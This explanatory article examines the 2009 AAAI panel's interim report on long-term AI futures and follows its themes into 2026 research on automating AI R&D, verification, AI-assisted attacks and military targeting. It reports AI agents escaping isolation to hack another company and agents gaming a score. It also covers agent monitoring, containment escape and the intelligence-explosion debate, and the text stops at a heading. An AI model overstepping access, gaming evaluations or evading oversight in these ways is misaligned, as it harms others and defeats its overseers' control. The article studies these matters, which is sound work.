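# The 2009 Interim Report of the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures

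## Who wrote the interim report, and why?

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who spent parts of 2008 and 2009 discussing how their field might affect society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the study as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The final report had not yet come out when Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarized the findings in August 2009 in a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that the panel was on the whole skeptical that machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence or that humans would lose control of them on a large scale.

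AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It runs conferences, publishes a magazine and awards grants, and its goals include the responsible use of AI and better public understanding of it. AAAI cannot regulate anyone, so its panel could only study, advise and publicize.

### What AAAI asked for

Under its terms of reference, which AAAI had put online by late July 2009, the panel was to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect that computers would match or surpass human abilities in various respects. It was to review and respond to concerns about people losing control of intelligent machines, and to examine social, economic and legal effects and how people's relations with computers might change. AAAI also wanted the panel to consider what anyone could usefully do in advance, including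 guidelines for research and policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

AAAI promised that the report would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", which leaves open whether the anxieties are justified. At least one outside reader, a blogger, took this wording as a sign of seriousness. He had thought from press coverage that the meeting didn't sound terribly interesting, but was impressed when he read the terms of reference two weeks later (*Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, 2009).

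Horvitz's later account is milder. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the panel was asked to consider opportunities, uncertainties and possible "rough edges", and whether early efforts could prevent problems. His summary of the panel's task omits the timing of AI successes and the prospect of machines surpassing people, though he mentioned that one group explored "more speculative long-term outcomes".

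### The ideas the panel had to answer

AAAI's terms of reference named I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge as sources of the idea that machine intelligence might rise unstoppably. Good was a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still more intelligent ones, and so on, in a process Good called an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make,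 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Even if each machine can design a better one, the argument leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how quickly the improvements would come. A commenter on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009) pointed out that a sequence can increase forever and still have a finite limit, as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never pass 1.

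Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term "technological singularity" for the moment when smarter-than-human machines bring change too fast to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds greater than ours would make a similar jump, and could build still greater minds even faster. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

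He considered human extinction possible, and he doubted that either of the obvious precautions would work. A machine that thought much faster than its keepers could talk its way out of confinement. Machines could instead be built with rules like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, but rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the rivals.

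The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word "Singularity" more broadly. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this change to a general acceleration of technology, of which machines designing machines is only a part. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He expected people to merge with their technology and to live as long as they wanted.

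Horvitz and Selman picked Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view, and put stories of robots out of control at the other end of the spectrum. Kurzweil called the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian", though his promises of indefinite life make the utopian label understandable. He had already argued against expert doubters that scientists are often so immersed in the difficulties of their current problem that they fail to see the long-term implications of their own work. Readers who accepted that argument were unlikely to consider the matter settled by a panel of working AI researchers.

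### Why in 2008?

Pressure from outside the field, not a laboratory result, prompted the study. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz told the reporter John Markoff that something new had happened in the previous five to eight years: technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resonated somewhat like the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. He felt that AI researchers would eventually have to give some kind of verdict because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and people's fears about intelligent machines.

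He could point to many examples. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the prospect of smarter-than-human machines plausible and unnerving. Kurzweil's book was about to become a film, and Singularity University began offering courses in Silicon Valley in the summer of 2009. Horvitz and Selman wrote that some panelists saw the study as taking place amid "a perception of urgency by non-experts".

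In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described the general sentiment as being that developments in AI called for careful study but not immediate action, and that the warnings from outside were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The panel therefore had two jobs that were in some tension: to find out whether the fears had any basis, and to calm them. Horvitz came close to stating the second outright in 2014, when he wrote of worries about loss of control that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". This doesn't make the panel's skepticism wrong, but it does mean that the chairs were responding to a public controversy as well as investigating a question.

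### Who took part

The chairs described the panelists as leading AI researchers, and the membership list supports this description. It includes Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Peter Stone, Manuela Veloso and Margaret Boden. AAAI divided the 25 members, including the two chairs, into three focus groups.

David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", which addressed popular fears about AI, including an intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". In the interim report, this group appears under the heading of shorter-term challenges, and its subjects are privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and malicious uses of AI. Although the group's title and the panel's charge both included timing,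 the interim report gives no dates for future advances. David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the group on ethical and legal challenges, which discussed questions such as who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen.

Surprisingly, McAllester, who was in charge of examining the intelligence explosion, thought that something very like it was coming. His friend Fortnow reported a conversation with him in *The Singularity*. McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity, but said that it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected two milestones: first computers that people can easily converse with, then a "chain reaction" in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways no computer can. This is Fortnow's summary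 of a chat, so the exact wording may not be reliable, but the gist is clear enough.

Other evidence suggests that AI researchers disagreed. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz (2015) presented the panel's findings to a later conference and included differences of opinion within the AI community about disruption and loss of control.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book on artificial moral agents came out that year, noticed a different limit to the membership. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they granted that some of the scientists had commented on AI's social effects before, but observed that "no members of the machine ethics community were at this event". Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that act on moral principles. Wallach and Allen were speaking up for their own field, but the panel did review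 efforts to develop principles for the behavior of autonomous systems, a subject machine ethicists work on, without any of them present.

### Asilomar, 2009 and 1975

The panelists talked for several months by email and phone before meeting in person at Asilomar, a conference center in Pacific Grove, California. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, while Markoff gave 25 February and the chairs wrote only that it was at the end of the month. AAAI's dates are preferable because it organized the meeting and attached them to a group photograph. The photograph shows 19 of the 25 members, all except Grosz, Stone, Oren Etzioni, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus and Alan Mackworth.

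Horvitz and Selman gave two reasons for meeting at Asilomar. It was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources.

The biologists had reason to hurry because, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts, transferring genes between species was new in the early 1970s and nobody knew whether the resulting organisms might endanger public health. A Stanford team under Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumor virus and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter announcing a voluntary moratorium. According to *Trust in Science*, it covered experiments that put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying pieces of DNA, and experiments that joined DNA from cancer-causing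 and other animal viruses to such pieces. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, date the Asilomar meeting to 24–27 February 1975. The meeting refined the ban and lifted part of it, guidelines followed, and the research continued.

The chairs wanted to borrow the idea that scientists are responsible for the social effects of their work, and they hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the 1975 report, for scientists and the public alike. "However, the symbolism stops there," Horvitz and Selman wrote. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and met amid a moratorium. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly found the pace somewhat disappointing. But the chairs also saw real-world applications arriving faster, people relying more on automation, and toolkits giving developers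 outside the research community access to advanced methods.

Selman later added a more practical difference. The DNA experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, and physical containment dealt with much of that danger. AI has no obvious counterpart to containment. Researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, he thought, but it would be much harder to restrict underlying technologies such as face recognition or the autonomy that self-driving cars need. Another difference is that in 1974 the people doing the experiments raised the concerns themselves, whereas the AI panel was responding to futurists, novelists and worried members of the public.

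Berg told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, a lesson he drew from 1975 that applies even when a problem is not urgent. He gave genetically modified foods as the example of what happens otherwise. Once the sides are entrenched, he said, "people talk right past each other". On that view, the slow pace of AI gave the panel a chance to start early rather than a reason to wait.

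### From closed meeting to front page

The Asilomar meeting was private, and the panel first presented its discussions to other scientists on 15 July 2009, when Horvitz and Selman moderated a one-hour session in Pasadena at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a major AI conference. IJCAI's program, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists six panelists: Tambe, Waltz, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Edwina Rissland. Of the three group chairs, only McAllester, who chaired the group on control, is missing from the list.

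Markoff's article, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", appeared ten days later, on 25 July, and reached a far larger audience. A photograph of a robot that plugs itself in to recharge had the caption "Servant now, master later?" Markoff opened by saying that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

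The article is calmer further down. The researchers agreed that they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They "generally discounted" highly centralized superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might spring up by itself from the internet. They worried about more immediate problems: criminals who use a synthetic voice that passes for human or mine smartphones for personal data, the loss of jobs to automation, and robots that kill without a human decision, which they believed already existed or soon would. Mitchell, a Carnegie Mellon professor, told Markoff that the meeting had changed his thinking. He came away wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's lives, but he did not say that he now expected superintelligence.

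The talk of limits on research had some basis. AAAI's terms of reference mentioned guidelines for research, and Horvitz suggested to Markoff that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory. But the interim report, which the chairs released in August, recommends doing more AI research and does not propose restricting it.

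## What did the report say about an intelligence explosion, and how well was it supported?

The panel's best-known finding is a single sentence in which Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". These are three different predictions, and a reason to doubt one is not necessarily a reason to doubt the others.

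An intelligence explosion is a claim about a mechanism, whereas a coming singularity is a claim about how fast and unpredictable change will become. Loss of control is about whether people can still direct or stop what they have built, and that can fail without any explosion. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recount. Those agents were not designing their successors. (It was also hardly the large-scale loss of control that the panel doubted.)

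It is hard to tell how strong the skepticism was. The interim report contains no probability, date, record of a vote or dissenting opinion, so "overall" could mean that 24 out of 25 people were doubters, or that only 15 were. The wording also gets stronger as the passage goes on. Being skeptical may only mean being unconvinced, but a few lines later Horvitz and Selman refer to "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", which is a judgement about probability, and to scientists' "overall comfort".

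The missing date is the most serious gap. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence explosion has a 1% chance of starting in any given year. The chance that it starts within *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% over 10 years and 39% over 50. Panelists who agreed on the annual risk could reasonably call an intelligence explosion unlikely over the next decade, but not over the next 50 years. Fifty years is a reasonable horizon because AAAI had asked about long-term futures.

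### The missing argument

Horvitz and Selman wrote that participants had reviewed earlier writings on an intelligence explosion, but they didn't name the writings or explain what was wrong with them. They also wrote that the public, futurists and science fiction writers tend to focus on radical outcomes and overlook more ordinary opportunities and problems. This is probably true, but it isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion.

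The report's closest thing to evidence is the remark that AI scientists found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". It appears in the passage on Asilomar, where it helps explain why AI in 2009 was unlike genetics in 1975. Horvitz and Selman did not connect it to the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. They could have argued that because progress had been slow, machines able to do AI research were a long way off, and so was any explosion those machines might cause.

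That is a decent reason not to have expected an explosion by 2015. It is a much weaker reason not to expect one in the long run, because a field's pace when people do all the research is a poor guide to its pace once machines do a large share. The disappointment was also relative to "hopes and expectations over the years", and a field can move quickly and fall short of very high hopes.

The panelists may well have had better reasons. They talked for months, and Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing with people outside the field "the rationale" for scientists' comfort, but the interim report doesn't include it. In 2010, one reader who was worried about AI complained on a web forum that he had yet to find anything from the panel to justify its position.

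Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, was harsher. A 2012 book on the singularity reprinted Horvitz and Selman with commentaries by Arel and Vinge. Arel thought the report reflected "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough, and that without one, people inevitably think of AI in its current narrow form. He believed a breakthrough might well come in the not so distant future, probably inspired by neuroscience. He said neuroscience had already inspired work such as deep learning, in which a program learns to recognize patterns through many layers of simple units.

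Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and to ask, for example, how long people would have before they lost control of the machines' development. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He gave little argument that a breakthrough was near, and "dismissing" is a bit unfair to a panel that asked for more research. But the question he chose as an example looks very good in retrospect.

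Vinge was friendlier, and especially agreed that AI research is only part of a much larger human undertaking and that improving how people and machines work together is important. He considered this, along with continued discussion, the most important measure for ensuring a good outcome. He didn't list the skepticism about a singularity among his points of agreement, but he didn't attack it either. He wrote as if the singularity were still on its way, and expected more and more people to take part in the endeavor, "mostly for happy reasons".

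### A believer in the chair

Fortnow recorded in *The Singularity* that McAllester, who chaired the group on this question, expected a "chain reaction" of self-improving computers. The interim report gives no indication that he held this view.

Good started with a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but McAllester thought computers would need the chain reaction before they could do anything humans can. If he was right, self-improvement could begin with machines that are still worse than people at many things, and the absence of human-level AI would be less reassuring than it sounds. He expected conversational computers, his earlier milestone, to appear first in useful automated help systems.

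McAllester's belief in an intelligence explosion doesn't refute the finding about the panel's overall view. His opinion may even have been compatible with it, since someone can consider an explosion certain eventually but unlikely soon. The interim report gives no date, so we can't tell whether he disagreed with his colleagues about the explosion itself or only about how far ahead to look.

### Unlikely, but worth studying

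Some panelists recommended more research to "better define" the term "intelligence explosion" and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. According to Horvitz and Selman, technical work would probably improve people's understanding of the likelihood, nature and risks of such events. But if researchers had yet to define the phenomenon properly, it is unclear exactly what the panel was calling unlikely.

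One commenter on Fortnow's post showed that whether an intelligence explosion is conceivable depends on how "more intelligent" is defined. If it means able to solve more problems in principle, no computer can build a more intelligent one, because the first computer could solve the same problems by simulating the new one step by step. If it means able to solve more problems in a reasonable time, a computer might well build a better one, just as people have built machines that do in moments arithmetic that a person couldn't finish in a century.

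The skepticism about an intelligence explosion and the call for definitions fit together best if "low likelihood" was a provisional estimate. An unlikely event can still be worth investigating if it would do severe damage and the investigation takes little effort. The call may also have come from the less skeptical panelists, since Horvitz and Selman described the skepticism as "overall" but attributed the call to "some panelists".

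On this reading there is no contradiction, but the order of the recommendations is still odd, because the panel wanted to tell outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely before anyone had done the research that might show how likely they were.

### How opinion changed

Many researchers soon became less relaxed. Selman recalled the panel's lack of urgency in slides he made for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He wrote that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", and that progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

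His main explanation was that machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning, assuming that something else would supply the perceptual input. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that the panelist Sebastian Thrun worked on in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once systems could see and hear, engineers could combine perception with those older methods.

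Deep learning was another part of the explanation. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before it worked well. Selman acknowledged that researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had moved away from neural networks, the programs deep learning uses. He also mentioned commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

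This weakens any argument based on the disappointing pace of AI. Progress had been slow, but within about five years an advance that most experts had not foreseen made that pace a poor guide to the future. Selman still saw important unknowns, including common sense. For example, if a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a computer has to work out that "it" refers to the table. Today's language models have largely overcome difficulties of this kind.

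Opinion had changed again by 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The comparison with 2009 is loose, partly because people can call something a severe risk without thinking it probable. The groups also differed, since many of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, while the panel came mostly from universities. Field and colleagues found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers, so this difference may explain some of the contrast with 2009.

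### Defining an explosion, 17 years later

Researchers, including Horvitz, have since done much of the defining and classifying that some panelists asked for. He co-wrote a paper with Chan and others that defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper distinguishes software improvements from hardware improvements. A loop of software improvements can run faster because developers can use an improved system to work on the next one almost immediately, while better chips have to be manufactured first.

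*From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead distinguishes fully autonomous self-improvement from weaker loops in which people still take part. It says the weaker kind is arguably already happening, but that self-improvement might stall if researchers can't scale up good feedback and evaluation fast enough.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes another argument, based on growth in research effort, that relies less on machines redesigning themselves. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers that developers can run grows about 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research. The argument depends heavily on the trends lasting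 until AI does as much research as people do. If they do, total research effort will suddenly start to grow enormously faster, perhaps enough for a century of technological progress in under a decade.

Chan and colleagues also put a number on the question that decides whether a software loop explodes. Better AI adds researchers, in effect, but further discoveries get harder to make. They call the balance between these forces *r*, the returns to research effort, and consider what happens once AI does all the research:

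- If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate.
- If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating for as long as *r* stays there.

The estimates they cite put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

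Limited computing power might well be another obstacle, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed. Still, others can check and dispute their argument, while the interim report offered no such argument for its skepticism.

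### AI that does AI research

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a standard exercise, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

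OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

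The most detailed experiment concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude agents tackled ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to two days. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

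Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents also cheated in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

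Another test came closer to Good's idea of machines improving their successors. Chen and colleagues had one model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. So a weaker AI can help train a stronger one. But people chose which failures to target and built the tests, and the aim was to improve the model's behavior rather than its intelligence.

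AI is much worse at deciding what to research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but almost all the models scored close to chance.

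*IdeaTaste* (2026) is a larger test. Six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the benchmark compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. In blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the low score was not a result of the models having good ideas that people had missed.

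The case for an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much this weakness matters. If progress comes mainly from choosing the right problems, current systems are very productive assistants but can't sustain an explosion by themselves. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI can speed up research a great deal even if it never acquires good judgment. That is plausible, but the tasks AI can't do will then take up more and more of researchers' time and limit the overall speed.

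The best available estimate of the total effect is still far from an explosion. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed the acceleration at Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had made as much benchmark progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and withheld the most useful evidence from publication, so outsiders can't fully check it.

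Doubling the pace of research is remarkable, but it falls short of an intelligence explosion, which, as Chan and colleagues define it, would compress years of research into months. They concluded that the gains from automation had not yet reached that threshold, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. The panel's skepticism has therefore not been proved wrong for the years up to 2026. Its "low likelihood" for the long term is much harder to defend now, and the interim report contains no argument that would help defend it.

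## What did the report ask for, and how has its advice aged?

The focus group that examined popular fears about AI wanted researchers to calm those fears. According to Horvitz and Selman, it suggested telling people and organizations that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted researchers to teach outsiders about "the promise of AI for enhancing the quality of human life" and focus on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". This was McAllester's group, although he expected self-improving computers himself.

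### Should scientists have reassured the public?

There is a good case for talking to the public early. Fear can turn people against useful technology, which is why Berg advised against waiting until the sides are entrenched. Public attention is also limited, and someone who worries about a robot uprising may not notice how much personal data companies are collecting. Mitchell wanted to speak out about that problem after Asilomar.

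But Berg's advice was about when to approach the public, not what to tell them. The AI panel proposed to tell people that there was little to fear, and Berg's own experience hardly supports that approach. In the 1970s, he and other biologists paused certain experiments until they had agreed on precautions, so people could see that they took the danger seriously.

The report also proposed reassuring the public before the research on how likely the radical outcomes were. That can be reasonable, since a geologist can call a major earthquake unlikely this year and still want more seismometers. But the geologist would name a period and explain the estimate. The interim report did neither, so readers had to trust that the scientists' comfort was justified.

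This was risky for the scientists too. By Selman's account, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later. Had scientists begun a campaign in 2009, they would have had to retract part of its message around 2014, and people who had believed them might reasonably have listened less the second time. They could more safely have told the public that most of the panel thought an intelligence explosion unlikely within some stated number of years, given the reasons, and added that researchers were studying the question in case they were wrong. The proposal allowed for such a message, since it included sharing the rationale. Its advice to direct attention to nearer problems has aged much better than its advice to reassure the public.

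### Verifying what systems can do

Immediately after describing the panel's skepticism, Horvitz and Selman reported "a shared sense" that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex computational systems might do, to minimize unexpected outcomes. This request seems to have had broader support than the call to define an intelligence explosion.

Engineers usually test a program by running it on many inputs, which doesn't show what it will do on the inputs they didn't try. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has some property on every input in a defined range. Someone first has to state that property exactly, which is fairly easy for "never crashes" but not for "never misleads its user." An AI model is also harder to analyze than an ordinary program because its behavior comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than from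 instructions a programmer wrote.

Progress since 2009 has accordingly been greater for ordinary software than for AI models. Formally verifying ordinary software used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Verified software can still have bugs, as Keles points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Nor does a proof that Claude writes about a library guarantee how Claude itself will behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of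 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations of ordinary-language rules into formal ones are usually well formed but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof may give false assurance. The most mature method is to monitor agents while they work, but its guarantees cover only the next step or the next few. In one study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely. The panel's request is therefore still largely unmet for AI models, where it matters most.

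### Privacy, handovers and explanations

The group on shorter-term challenges wanted researchers to redouble their work on using AI to protect privacy. Horvitz and Selman mentioned existing methods that let organizations personalize their services while enhancing people's privacy. For example, a phone might learn its owner's habits without sending the raw data to anyone. The chairs presented AI as a remedy and did not suggest limits on what companies may collect, though Mitchell was worried about the collection itself.

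The same group asked for more investment in collaboration between people and machines, so that each could contribute what the other does badly, with "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control". A self-driving car shows why such transitions are difficult. The car has to detect that it is approaching a situation it can't handle, early enough for a driver who has been looking elsewhere to understand the road and take over. It also has to avoid requesting help so often that the automation is useless.

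A good handover therefore depends on how well the machine can judge and communicate its own uncertainty. Horvitz and Selman asked for machines that could better explain "their reasoning, goals, and uncertainties".

The chairs classed all this as shorter-term challenges, but it is just as relevant to loss of control. People can hardly take back control of a system if they don't know its goals or when they need to step in. So the practical advice is useful even to someone who rejects the panel's skepticism. It also suggests that the distinction between radical outcomes and nearer problems, on which the outreach proposal relied, was never very clear.

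### Malicious use

Horvitz and Selman considered whether criminals or hostile governments might use AI for their own ends. "To our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred," they wrote, but they found future attacks easy to imagine. Malware might draw on more and more sources of information about people, analyze a person or organization in depth over a long time, and then carry out a damaging attack that was sophisticated and perhaps secretive. They recommended new work on security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modeling, which means building a picture of how a particular person behaves. A program might use that picture to detect, for example, that someone else is using an employee's account.

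The interim report asked researchers to start work on AI-driven crime "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". This is a sensible attitude to an uncertain threat. It is quite different from the attitude behind the outreach proposal, since nobody on the panel seems to have suggested telling the public that AI-driven crime was unlikely because it hadn't happened yet.

By 2026 AI-assisted attacks were common. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in them since September. Attackers combine cheap AI models with software that security teams developed to test their own defenses. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker only chose the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the AI agent had found and exploited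 a well-known type of flaw. The chairs were right about the danger, but they had pictured something subtler. Today's attacks exploit familiar weaknesses and are so noisy that defenders can easily detect them, though the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them, so much of the problem is neglect, which more research wouldn't have fixed. The request for research on defenses still looks wise, because a senior official at the agency expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term and thinks autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

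### Who answers for a machine's decision?

The group on ethical and legal issues considered systems that might one day make high-stakes decisions or advise people on them. Horvitz and Selman gave medical therapy and weapons targeting as examples. The group discussed how well current law would apply to such systems, and in particular who should be liable when one does something harmful that nobody foresaw.

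Suppose a system recommends a drug that harms the patient. The doctor followed advice she had no practical way to check, the hospital bought a product that had passed its tests, and the developer never programmed the error, which the system learned from data. Each has a fairly good excuse. The patient gets no compensation if the law accepts all the excuses, but rejecting them all may lead doctors and developers to avoid systems that would have done more good than harm.

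In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman recommended more research and wanted to involve ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, but they didn't offer a solution. That was reasonable for a panel of AI researchers, though it makes this part of the report closer to a list of questions than to advice.

Targeting is no longer a hypothetical example. The US military's Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders can't yet tell how much AI contributed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and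 too much reliance on AI, and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian Schoolchildren* (2026) also mentions reduced staffing for the prevention of civilian harm. According to O'Connor, however, former officials say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people using them may be unable to keep up. The chairs' wording, "making (or advising people on)" such decisions, was well chosen, because a person may formally decide and still do little more than approve what the system recommends. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the targets, which makes meaningful human control harder.

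AAAI had asked the panel to consider policies that might constrain autonomous systems, but the interim report proposes none for weapons. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, complains that the Pentagon still has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing such harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result. If he is right, the panel's question about liability was too narrow, because assigning blame for one strike does little to prevent another like it unless someone also finds out what went wrong.

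### Machines that seem to care

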